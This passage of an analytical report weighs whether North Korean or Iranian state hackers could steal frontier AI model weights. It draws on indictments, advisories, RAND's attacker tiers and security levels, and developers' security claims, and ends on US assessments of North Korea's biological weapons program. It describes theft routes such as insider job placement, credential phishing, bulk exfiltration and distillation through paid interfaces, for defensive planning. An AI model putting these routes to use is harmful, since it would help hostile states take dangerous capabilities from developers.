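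A worker hired this way doesn't need to break in, because the employer supplies a laptop and a password. How much this access helps him steal weights depends on how many employees can read the files. If only a few long-serving engineers can, a new remote programmer is not much closer to the weights than an outsider, though he can learn who those engineers are. The group behind the Axios attack has also taken part in these schemes, according to SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK's Sapphire Sleet*, so it may be able to combine inside knowledge with an outside attack.

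### Whether any state has stolen frontier weights

As of November 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that any state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The leaks that people usually cite are different. For example, Meta's LLaMA weights spread across the internet in 2023 after the company had given copies to approved researchers, so nobody had to break into Meta to get them.

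People also use the word "theft" for distillation, in which a rival sends a model a great many questions through its ordinary paid interface and trains a second model on the answers, without copying the weights. Google reported a rise in such attempts in late 2025, according to iAfrica. The second model imitates the original's behaviour but may be weak on any subject the original refused to discuss, which for a well-guarded model would include biological weapons. Limits on outgoing data would not stop distillation, because the answers leave as ordinary traffic.

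The lack of a confirmed theft is hard to interpret. OpenAI disclosed the Axios and TanStack incidents, both much less serious than the loss of a model, but it could hardly have kept them quiet because it needed millions of Mac users to update their applications. A developer that lost its weights would not need its users to do anything, and would have commercial reasons to say little. It might also fail to notice the loss, as the South Korean court did with its own.

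### Thieves for money or for the state

North Korea's hackers may leave weights alone because they are busy making money. Google describes UNC1069 as financially motivated, and Amazon concluded the same about the package attacks, since compromising one popular package can give a thief access to thousands of organisations at once. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told The Hacker News (2026) that North Korean hackers had historically used such attacks to steal cryptocurrency. The companies with altered Claude Code settings were also in the cryptocurrency business. A unit that spends six months on an AI developer gives up time in which it might steal billions of dollars from an exchange.

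Rim's indictment is the best evidence that North Korea's hacking for money and its espionage can't be sharply separated, because it describes ransoms helping to pay for espionage. Prosecutors allege that his group extorted hospitals, in some cases for only two or three bitcoin, and spent some of the proceeds on renting servers. Its members then allegedly used rented servers to steal from NASA, air force bases and defence companies. The stolen information included material on uranium processing, military aircraft and satellites, which prosecutors connect to North Korea's military and nuclear ambitions. The group allegedly even took research data from an energy company in China, North Korea's most important partner.

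The label "financially motivated" is also weak evidence of what a group will steal next. Security companies infer motive mainly from a group's past targets, and they don't see its orders. If North Korea's government ordered UNC1069 to look for model weights, Google would still call the group financially motivated until someone caught it looking. Even a group that wanted only money might steal weights to demand a ransom, sell them, or run a model that helps with the next theft.

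The division of labour among North Korea's hacking groups is a more serious obstacle. The best evidence of terabytes being copied concerns Andariel, while UNC1069 and TraderTraitor carried out most of the recent attacks on software developers. An operation against a frontier AI developer would need both kinds of skill, and no public report shows these groups combining them. But the groups serve the same state, and according to The Record the Reconnaissance General Bureau houses both Andariel and Lazarus, so an order to cooperate would pass through few layers of command.

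The view that North Korean hackers are after money fits nearly everything that the groups closest to AI developers have done so far. It is still a poor basis for deciding how well to protect weights, because the government can change what its hackers are after much faster than a developer can rebuild its defences. Their ability to break in is well established, and the main doubt is whether they could then copy out a terabyte of data without being stopped by people watching for it. An intruder at an AI developer who ignored passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and looked for the model files would be an early sign that the hackers' orders had changed. No public report describes a North Korean hacker doing this.

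## What indictments and advisories show about Iran's cyber operations

US prosecutors accuse one group of Iranian hackers of stealing about ten times as much data as North Korean hackers allegedly took from the Oregon defence company. The larger volume may not mean that Iran is at least as able as North Korea to copy a frontier model, because the Iranian group took its data in small amounts from hundreds of universities. Most of the Iranian operations that governments publicised in 2026 also aimed to damage systems rather than copy data.

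### Who the hackers work for

Iran's two main sponsors of hacking are the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security. Both also use contractors.

French agencies distinguish two units within the Guards' Cyber-Electronic Command, according to The National's *Inside Iran's cyber-hacking operations* (2026). Shahid Kaveh attacks industrial equipment and operates under online identities such as CyberAv3ngers. Shahid Shoostari, also known as Emennet Pasargad, has mostly attacked symbolic targets. France links it to the January 2023 hack of the satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo's online shop and to the compromise of a French video-display company shortly before the 2024 Paris Olympics.

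Iran's intelligence ministry uses hacking to intimidate. The Justice Department seized four of the ministry's websites, which it connected to psychological operations and the repression of Iranians abroad. Two of the sites used the name Handala. The ministry's hackers often steal personal information and publish it to embarrass the victim. Filterwatch's *From Massacre to War* describes an escalation of such repression during the protests of late 2025 and early 2026 and the war that followed. In August 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned several people it connected to the ministry over breaches of American infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026).

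Iran's hackers are easier to classify by their operations than by their identity, because state units are hard to tell from contractors and group names are used inconsistently. The French Foreign Ministry's *Cybersecurity* (2026) calls Emennet Pasargad, which the European Union sanctioned in March 2026, a private company, but French agencies use the same name for a unit of the Guards. US agencies list "APT Iran" as another name for CyberAv3ngers, but Orange Cyberdefense's *APT IRAN Group* describes a group that formed on 28 February 2026 and has ties to both the Guards and the ministry.

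### Thirty-one terabytes from universities

The strongest evidence that Iran can steal data in bulk is the case against the Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran. The Justice Department's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, published in March 2018, alleges that two of the defendants founded it in about 2013 to help Iranian universities and research organisations steal access to foreign scientific material. Its hackers researched professors' work, then emailed them, posing as colleagues who admired a recent article. Links in the emails led to fake login pages that captured their passwords. The hackers targeted more than 100,000 accounts and got into about 8,000, at 320 universities in 22 countries, between 2013 and at least December 2017.

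The announcement puts the amount the hackers took at "over 30 terabytes" in one place and "at least approximately 31.5" terabytes in another. The more precise figure covers only the universities. The hackers also allegedly copied mailboxes from 47 companies and several government bodies, but prosecutors gave no volume for those.

A new indictment in August 2026 added eight defendants, for a total of 17. It alleges the theft of at least 31 terabytes, according to a Justice Department release that Iran Watch reproduces. Defense One (2026) reports that the targets included 144 American universities, the same number as in 2018, and 178 foreign ones, two more than before. In eight more years, investigators evidently identified more of the people involved but hardly any more stolen data. All of these figures are allegations, and the original nine defendants were fugitives when prosecutors announced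 the charges.

The 31.5 terabytes average about four gigabytes per compromised account, or just under 100 gigabytes for each of the 320 universities over almost five years. The North Koreans allegedly took about thirty times that university average from a single company in little more than a month. A few of the university thefts may have been very large, but prosecutors did not describe any.

The theft was also easier because much of the material was journals, theses and electronic books, which university libraries let professors download. A hacker with a professor's password could download them the same way, and the traffic would have looked like heavy use by that professor. One Iranian website then sold stolen papers, and another sold access to professors' accounts. A frontier developer's weights would be harder to steal this way, because few employees need to read the files and hardly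 anyone has a routine reason to send them outside the company.

The hackers targeted companies by trying commonly used passwords on many accounts at once. When a password worked, they copied the whole mailbox and often set it to forward new messages to them. The victims included 11 technology companies and a biotechnology company. Forwarding could continue unnoticed for a long time. A developer's email would help a thief learn who has access to what, but a mailbox is small and would not contain the weights.

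The case shows that an Iranian contractor can organise a theft lasting years and store tens of terabytes on servers abroad, for a state that wants foreign science. It gives little evidence about whether the same people could get a single large file out of a network whose owner was watching for such a theft.

### Signs of quieter work

Iran kept spying after Mabna. The National (2026) quotes a 2025 Microsoft report that Iran's intelligence services were "conducting long-term espionage against critical infrastructure", with a heavy focus on regional adversaries. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports that in November 2026 the FBI's deputy director told Congress that Iran, like Russia and North Korea, was still spying through computer networks and seeking access to American infrastructure that it could use in a crisis. Such access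 is useless once the victim finds it, so some Iranian hackers must know how to stay hidden, although this is easier for an intruder who sends out very little data.

Some of the spying is also preparation for sabotage. DomainTools' *Iran's Intelligence Group 13* describes a team inside Shahid Kaveh that combines espionage with industrial sabotage and psychological warfare. Documents attributed to the team in 2021 compiled intelligence on cargo ships, petrol stations and maritime communications. Studying petrol stations in order to attack them takes different skills from removing a terabyte of data unnoticed.

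On 11 March 2026 a hacking group linked to Iran said it had erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company and taken 50 terabytes of data. If investigators confirmed the claim, it would change this picture, because 50 terabytes from one victim is far more than Mabna took from all of its victims. ODNI (2026), the annual threat assessment from the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, reports both numbers as the group's own claims and does not endorse them. The group described the attack as retaliation for American strikes, so it had a strong motive to exaggerate.

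If the claim were true, the erased computers would not make it less worrying, because attracting attention hinders thieves only if they have not finished copying the data.

### Disruption in 2025 and 2026

Iran has a long history of destructive cyberattacks. In 2012 the Shamoon attack wiped tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, according to NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*. More recent operations have targeted the programmable logic controllers that run pumps, valves and other industrial machinery. In a campaign that began in November 2023, the group CyberAv3ngers targeted an Israeli-made brand of controller and compromised at least 75 devices.

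Seven American agencies, including the FBI, published advisory AA26-097A, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), on 7 April 2026 and updated it on 22 July. Since at least March, a group connected to Iran had been disrupting controllers at water utilities, energy companies and local governments. The hackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to misconfigured controllers that were directly reachable from the internet. Some victims lost money or had to interrupt operations. The most serious changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so machinery could become unsafe without its operators knowing.

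The July update adds that the hackers also copied files off the controllers, and that investigators later found the programs altered or deleted. This is data theft, but the files are tiny compared with a frontier model, and the hackers seem to have wanted them for sabotage. The FBI links some of the internet addresses involved to the group from as early as January 2025, fourteen months before the first disruption in the advisory. The group may have been preparing during that time, or it may just have been using the same servers for something else.

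The advisory names CyberAv3ngers only for similar earlier activity. French agencies were more definite about a later attack, which they blamed on Shahid Kaveh. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers overheated refrigeration systems at about 700 commercial sites, ruining stock and starting at least 15 fires. The agencies cited reused servers, traces of Farsi, a tool for finding devices exposed to the internet, and claims relayed by the unit's own news outlet. The use of that tool suggests that the hackers chose their victims because they were easy to reach. Iran denies involvement. Its ambassador in Paris said that if Iran had such capabilities, it would not use them against European countries.

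American and French officials suspect Iran in other cases, including breaches of water systems in at least seven US states and of two tankers bound for Texas. These attributions are less firm than the one in the refrigerator case.

The public record probably exaggerates Iran's preference for disruption, because disruptive attacks are hard to miss and successful espionage can go undetected. Indictments also take years. The first Mabna charges came about five years after the hacking began, so if Iranian hackers copied something important in 2026, an indictment might not appear until the 2030s.

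### What the wars changed

Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, and a larger American and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. ODNI judged that Iran had struggled in the first war to defend itself against Israeli cyber attacks and to respond with its own. Three weeks into the 2026 campaign, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, described the regime as "intact but largely degraded" in her *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026).

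Iran's government had also cut the country off from most of the internet, which hampered its own hackers. An analyst told AFP in March 2026 that complex attacks were unlikely until the hackers regained fixed connections, because satellite links support major operations less well. The same limit would make it harder to receive a terabyte of stolen data inside Iran, though a thief could store it on a rented server abroad, as Mabna did with the journals it stole, until the connection returned.

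Simpler attacks continued despite the wars, and American agencies thought that campaigns against US infrastructure had escalated, probably in response to the hostilities. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin testified in November that Iranian hackers were increasingly targeting transport, healthcare, water, energy and finance. Retaliation has to be quick and visible to deter anyone. Stealing a frontier model could take months and bring benefits only years later, if at all, and a state at war would have to divert skilled people from retaliation to attempt it.

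Iran may still be improving. Yossi Karadi, head of Israel's cyber directorate, told *The Wall Street Journal* that Iran was "learning from the last war", and Dickson and Harding, in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, warn against underestimating Iran's rapid progress. Iran attacks Israel constantly, so Karadi has more information than most and also more reason to sound the alarm. Both warnings concern attacks on infrastructure, and getting better at sabotage may not make Iran better at theft.

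### Iran and the AI industry

Iran has attacked the AI industry's buildings. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that in March 2026 Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and knocked out banking and payment services. On 3 April a Revolutionary Guards general published a video threatening OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States attacked Iranian power and desalination plants, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The article also cites a count of 29 technology facilities on Iran's target list. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that channels linked to the Guards circulated the names of 18 companies as potential targets, including Nvidia, Intel, Google, Meta and the Emirati AI firm G42.

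These strikes and threats show that Iran sees AI infrastructure as part of its enemies' strength, but they are not evidence that it wants the models. Striking a data centre doesn't give Iran a model it can run, and if Iran's commanders hoped to steal weights from the Gulf, they would have some reason not to destroy the data centres there.

The case closest to theft of model weights involves employees. In February 2026, a US grand jury indicted three engineers, all Iranian nationals, for allegedly stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* says that some of the data went to Iran. Bloomberg's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that the secrets concerned the Tensor processor in Google's Pixel phones. The charges are trade secret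 theft and obstruction of justice, not spying for a government.

None of these cases involves Iranian hackers breaking into a frontier AI developer, a cloud provider or a chip company, or taking a model's weights. North Korean hackers, by contrast, have reached one of OpenAI's automated systems, though only by accident.

### Where Iran falls short of North Korea

Iran is furthest behind on the second of the six conditions, the ability to steal the weights. ODNI wrote that Iran had used cyber attacks effectively against "poorly defended targets and weaker opponents, such as Albania", but that North Korea's use of insiders threatened targets with stronger defences. The analyst who spoke to AFP ranked Iran behind North Korea, Russia and China in sophistication.

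A theft from a poorly defended target is weaker evidence of skill because a mediocre team could have carried it out too. In an invented example, an excellent team succeeds against a typical university 95% of the time and a mediocre team 80% of the time, while against a well-defended company they succeed 30% and 3% of the time. If a team is initially thought equally likely to be excellent or mediocre, the estimated chance that it is excellent should rise from 50% to only 54% after it steals from the university, but to 91% after it steals from the company.

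The hackers stole from 320 universities, but they used much the same trick against a weakness the universities shared, so the number of victims is limited evidence of their skill. The amount of data stolen is no better as evidence, because it depends on how much the victims had and how closely they monitored it. Hackers with almost any level of skill above the basic could have taken 31 terabytes of library downloads.

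North Korea's largest data thefts are open to some of the same doubt. But no publicly known Iranian operation matches the break-in at Binance, a well-defended target, and the only Iranian theft comparable to the terabytes that North Koreans allegedly took from the Oregon company rests on an unverified boast. Mabna's personalised emails show that Iranian hackers can be persuasive, but Mabna targeted 100,000 professors, whereas the North Koreans spent months on a few engineers.

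Iran and North Korea differ less on the first condition, wanting the weights. Iran has paid hackers to steal scientific work for its researchers. It has also had a national AI strategy since 2021, but sanctions have held it back, according to Recorded Future (2026). A state that struggles to build good models has an obvious reason to steal one. But North Korea's spying is more closely connected to weapons, since ODNI says its hackers steal information "to fill gaps in the regime's weapons programs". ODNI makes no such statement about Iran's hackers, whose most visible work since February 2026 has been retaliation.

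Hacking records are less useful for judging the third condition, whether a state could run a stolen model. North Korea's thefts bring in billions of dollars that could pay for chips. Iran's known operations earn little, but Iran has oil to sell and does not depend on its hackers for money.

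## Expert attacker tiers and where North Korea and Iran fall

The usual scale for comparing attackers comes from a 2024 RAND study, which sorts attacks into five tiers of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and pairs each tier with a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should withstand it. A serious North Korean operation against a frontier developer would most likely fall in OC4. Iran has shown only OC3 ability, though it might reach OC4 in an operation that mattered enough to its government.

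### The five tiers

The table summarises RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reused unchanged in a later RAND report.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists, or better hackers attacking at random |
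| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals, or strong groups making low-priority attacks |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
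| OC4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, in a handful of top-priority operations |

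The tiers describe operations, not countries. A state that can mount an OC4 operation will also run many smaller ones, and RAND thinks the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

Each row is roughly an upper limit. An operation with 150 people and $30 million is too big for OC4, so it counts as OC5, although it is far weaker than the strongest operations in that tier. OC5 allows ten times as many people as OC4 and 100 times as much money. RAND describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum and tells readers to choose the best fit. It also says the definitions override the examples of actors, which matters for Iran.

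### How the experts scored the attacks

RAND listed 38 ways to get closer to a model's weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible these ways were for each tier of attacker. After several rounds of comments and some workshops, it settled on a rough average for each score. Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 ways.

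These scores are judgments rather than measurements. Each score is the rough likelihood that one operation could use the route against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An operation counts as a success if it gets the attackers closer to the weights, even if they never reach them. A developer with much better defences therefore can't use the scores to work out how likely it is to lose its model.

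The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 but much less about the two upper tiers, which matter most for states. Secrecy is probably part of the reason. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If they are right, public cases understate what states can do, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

Eight of the 38 routes scored as infeasible for the three lower tiers but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against any of them.

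### North Korea

RAND did not assign North Korea a tier. Its only figure on the country is an allegation, from a 2015 BBC report on a defector's warnings, that cyber operations take 10% to 20% of the military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million. That figure is old and hard to verify, and North Korea's thefts since then have made it a poor guide to what the country can now afford.

RAND's catalogue of past attacks also includes two that the US government blames on North Korea: the 2014 attack on Sony and the WannaCry outbreak, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Neither shows expertise ahead of public knowledge. The Sony attackers used a password-guessing program, and WannaCry relied on a leaked exploit that the US National Security Agency had reportedly discovered years earlier.

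The largest cryptocurrency thefts look like OC3 operations if one counts only the people and time that outsiders can see. RAND describes an OC3 operation as ten professionals working for several months. TraderTraitor may have a dozen or so members, and its campaign against Binance lasted almost five months. Inventing an employer and running some servers probably cost far less than $1 million.

But North Korea could commit more than one unit to a theft that its leaders badly wanted. It has thousands of other hackers, and it shelters them from foreign courts. It has placed workers under false identities in American companies, which is one of RAND's 38 routes, and its hackers copied data from a South Korean court network for two years. OC4's $10 million budget is about 0.14 per cent of what TRM Labs says North Korea stole in 2026. On balance, OC4 fits North Korea best, though the match is poorest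 in intercepting foreign communications, where the country is probably weak because it is isolated and has few companies abroad.

The argument for placing North Korea in OC5 is mostly about money. After the Binance theft, its hackers probably still held more than $3 billion, enough to pay for a $1 billion operation if they could launder it. The government can also keep people on one target for years without having to show a profit. Because the tiers are upper limits, a North Korean operation that went well beyond 100 people or $10 million would count as OC5.

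North Korea appears to lack the expertise and access. One example is its supply of zero-days, software flaws the maker does not yet know about. RAND put their market price at $10,000 to $2.5 million each, so even 50 of the most expensive would cost $125 million. North Korea could afford that if anyone would sell to it, but RAND says that flaws an attacker finds for itself generally stay secret longer than bought ones. China requires researchers by law to report flaws to the state before they tell the maker. A similar law would give North Korea little, because it has no comparable security industry. It also has no leverage over the companies that make chips and network equipment. An OC5 operation would also occupy 1,000 specialists, many of whom could otherwise be stealing money.

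North Korea can therefore pay for an OC5 operation but probably can't staff one. A developer should expect a well-funded OC4 attacker that may keep trying for more than a year.

### Iran

RAND mentions Iran only as a victim. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, illustrates the top tier well. The attackers used at least four zero-days, and they reportedly set up front companies and attacked five suppliers to get one mechanic into the enrichment plant at Natanz. No publicly known Iranian operation has been nearly as sophisticated.

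A better comparison is the 2014 attack on the Sands casino company, also in RAND's catalogue, which US intelligence blamed on Iran. The attackers broke into a poorly protected test server and found a senior engineer's credentials there. This fits US intelligence's view that Iran does best against weak defences.

RAND's examples of typical OC4 actors include many foreign intelligence agencies, which would put Iran in that tier. Iran's intelligence ministry and Revolutionary Guards can shelter hackers from prosecution and fund work that lasts for years, as the Mabna Institute's thefts from universities did. As an oil exporter, Iran can also easily afford to spend $10 million.

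The OC4 definition is harder for Iran to meet because it calls for the equivalent of 100 experienced people from several professions working on one target for a year. Iran may well employ that many, but its known operations relied mainly on guessed passwords, fake login pages and equipment exposed to the internet, which an OC2 or OC3 team could manage. The war also leaves it with fewer people to spare. Iran's demonstrated ability fits OC3, though it might reach OC4 for an operation that its leaders made a top priority. This placement is less certain than North Korea's because Iran's best hackers may not have been caught.

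### What the security levels demand

RAND wrote a benchmark for each security level that lists the minimum measures a system would probably need to reach it. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | What it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateurs | Multifactor login, access controls, standard commercial security products | Not specified |
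| SL2 | Likely stops most opportunistic professionals | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that resists copying, an insider threat program | Two |
| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, specialists in state attackers | Four |
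| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by leading cyber powers | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material | Eight |

If the biological weapons risk from states stealing weights comes mainly from North Korea and Iran, developers need security close to SL4. SL3 still comes first, because it protects against insiders and attackers who pose as insiders, and North Korean hackers usually get in by deceiving or impersonating staff. SL4 adds protection against copying out a terabyte of data while defenders are watching, the stage of an attack at which North Korea's ability is least proven.

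At SL4, the developer stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Hardware rather than software limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted during processing except inside a protected part of the chip. Visitors to the data centre can't bring devices near the weights, and the company tests employees' integrity from time to time. Its security team must include people who have dealt with intelligence agencies and can find zero-days themselves.

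SL4 does not guarantee that every attack will be stopped. If it stopped each OC4 operation with 90% probability, five independent attempts would have a 41% chance of at least one success. North Korea can probably mount far fewer large operations than the top cyber powers, so SL4 would protect a developer from North Korea for longer.

Meeting SL5 changes how a company works. A model's weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users. Everyone who enters the room where the weights are stored is supervised, and even approved staff cannot carry large amounts of data out. Software and hardware may come only from the developer or extremely reliable suppliers, and security takes priority over keeping the service running.

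In 2024 RAND said that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It gave no date but said some of the work might take years. In a later essay for IFP, an American think tank, researchers behind the RAND study again described SL5 as years away and estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres would require tens of billions of dollars. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, still calls protecting weights from top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

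*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft by a non-profit task force, gives the most detailed timetable. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. To keep that option, developers would have to start now on buildings, chips and staff vetting, which they cannot add quickly later. The draft confines each set of machines with direct access to the weights to a single building. Any transfer above a fixed limit has to leave on encrypted physical media, which could make it impossible to train a model across several sites. The task force doesn't yet know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help.

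Thiergart and colleagues' primary example of a developer that needs SL5 is one close to fully automating AI research, whose models the most capable states would be willing to spend $1 billion to steal. They do not base the need for SL5 on biological weapons. A developer worried only about North Korea or Iran getting help with biological weapons would have little reason to delay SL4 while it worked towards SL5.

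### Stolen ideas

A thief can also take a developer's techniques, such as a better way to train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same tiers to these "algorithmic insights" and found them harder to guard than weights, because a person can pass some of them on in a short conversation. They listed 44 attack routes and consulted 20 experts, who considered human intelligence (spying through people) the most serious threat. North Korea already interviews engineers for invented jobs, and it could use those interviews to collect such insights.

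A state with few chips gains much less from stealing training methods than from stealing weights. It only has to run a stolen model, whereas using a stolen method takes the computing power, data and engineers to train one. North Korea could sell or trade a method to a better-equipped state, but it could not quickly use the method to get help with a weapon.

Protection at the upper levels is also harder on employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships at the fourth level, and on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work at the fifth. The argument about weak weapons programs implies that a developer should spend on protecting its weights before it imposes these rules. It still needs to keep secret how it secures the weights, because those details would directly help a thief.

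### Whether AI raises an attacker's tier

RAND's tiers are based partly on people and time, and AI can replace some of both. RAND suspected in 2024 that personalised deceptive emails would be among the first attack methods AI improved, since language models were already automating them. If AI let a team of ten do the work of 30, it would still fall well short of OC4's 100 people, and it would not gain legal cover or an employee inside the target. North Korea already has legal cover and has placed workers inside American companies, so AI could add the skilled labour its best unit most lacks.

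The North Korean cases described earlier suggest that this has begun at the lower end, though people still direct the operations. According to IFP's essay, attackers will probably adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve anything they add to a critical system. This makes Iran less likely to stay in OC3, because it seems to lack experienced people, and that is the gap AI is most likely to fill.

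### What developers claim about their own security

No leading developer appears to have publicly claimed to meet SL4. Anthropic comes closest to saying which attackers it has prepared for. The protections it activated in 2025 were meant to stop sophisticated attackers without state backing, so they did not cover a deliberate attack by North Korea. The company has not promised to reach SL4 alone.

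IFP's essay also criticised Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Google DeepMind planned SL2 security for a model that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 is not supposed to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, let alone states. According to the essay, OpenAI's policy for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely did not commit the company to any concrete security measure. Both companies may have changed their policies since.

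Outside estimates of developers' actual security are low but rest on thin evidence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3, but the paper is a proposal for new institutions, not an audit. Its statement is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim of the same year, since sophisticated attackers without state backing are roughly those that SL3 should stop. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. A developer that allowed this would fail even SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

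Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are somewhat more generous. They think most frontier developers might already use the lower-level measures and could probably start on the third level now. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed to the SL5 draft, so the companies know what stronger protection involves. But if these estimates are roughly right, the best-protected developers are at about SL3, one level below what they would need against a determined North Korean operation.

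## Government assessments, defectors and imagery on North Korea's biological weapons program

North Korea's hackers are probably good enough to threaten a frontier developer, but it is harder to tell whether its biologists are unskilled enough to gain much from a stolen model. No inspector has the right to enter the country's laboratories, and the US government has changed its public account of the program several times in 25 years. It now accuses North Korea of running an offensive biological weapons program, but it has published almost nothing about how good the program's scientists are.

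### The compliance report

The main official source is the US State Department's compliance report, a yearly public assessment of whether countries keep their arms control commitments. American law requires the report, and the unclassified version is supposed to contain as much information as possible (U.S. State Department, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, 2023). The intelligence agencies supply the factual evidence, and the Director of National Intelligence has to concur with the result (U.S. State Department, 2024). The findings therefore carry more weight than one department's opinion, but outsiders can't check the intelligence behind them.

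The U.S. State Department (2025) assessed that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" biological weapons program and is violating the Biological Weapons Convention. This assessment is in the April 2025 edition of the department's report, which covers 2024 and appears to be the latest one public. The department wrote that North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s, and that it can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins that could serve as weapons, can edit genes, and could probably deliver agents covertly by unconventional means.

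In this report, the department uses "program" for any effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire, develop, modify, produce or keep biological agents for possible use as weapons. Such an effort would probably include at least one of four things: work on agents or devices to disperse them, production facilities, training or plans for use, and actual use. A single laboratory doing weapons research on the leadership's orders could count as a program.

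The accusation of a treaty violation goes further. The convention does not expressly ban research, so the department must believe that North Korea has done more than research. But it did not identify sites, describe tests, or estimate the size of stocks or the number of trained staff. In the same edition, it called Russia's program "highly capable" but did not use those words for North Korea's.

UN inspectors in Iraq used a stricter test in the 2000s. They looked for a political decision to have a program, basic knowledge of the agents, facilities with skilled staff, delivery systems, and measures to protect and hide the work. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, applied this test to the public record on North Korea up to 2020. It concluded that North Korea "may have or have had" a program, and was least sure about the facilities and skilled staff. Some of the disagreement between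 the US government and its critics comes from this difference in definitions.

### How the wording has changed

The table shows how the compliance report has described North Korea over time. The entries up to 2020 come from the Stimson Center's review, and the 2023 entry comes from Korea JoongAng Daily's *North can genetically engineer biological weapons, U.S. report warns* (2024).

| Edition | What the State Department reported |
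|---|---|
| 2001 | A "dedicated, national-level effort" to get biological weapons. North Korea had produced agents and might have made weapons from them, though its biotechnology was rudimentary |
| 2005 | A mature offensive program, possibly with weapons ready for use. Vaccine work largely matched the country's health needs |
| 2010 | No claim that North Korea was violating the treaty |
| 2011 | Continuing biological research, with no link drawn to weapons |
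| 2016 | North Korea left out for lack of sufficient information |
| 2018 | North Korea left out again. Some parts of a weapons program, such as research and planning, do not violate the treaty |
| 2019 and 2020 | A treaty violation. North Korea had produced agents and might have made weapons from them, but US insight into the program was fragmented |
| 2023 | "At least a limited capability" to engineer genes |
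| 2024 and 2025 | A "dedicated, national-level offensive" program, with the capability to edit genes using CRISPR |

The 2024 edition led to speculation that North Korea's program had improved, but much of its most quoted phrase dated from 2001. In 2001, 2019 and 2020 the department said North Korea had produced agents, but in 2025 it said only that North Korea could produce them. It also left out its earlier admission that its insight was fragmented, without saying whether that insight had improved.

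These changes are a poor guide to what was happening in North Korea. Other parts of the government changed their wording even faster. In June 2000 the CIA described North Korea as capable of producing and delivering a wide variety of agents, and a year later as "possibly capable". In 2004 its director told Congress that North Korea was building a legitimate biotechnology industry that added to its weapons potential. A new director testified in 2005 that the country had an active program and possibly weapons ready for use. The annual testimony then omitted the subject for 12 years. A program can't have changed that much between 2004 and 2005, so the change in testimony must have come from new intelligence, a new reading of the old intelligence, or a different view of what to make public.

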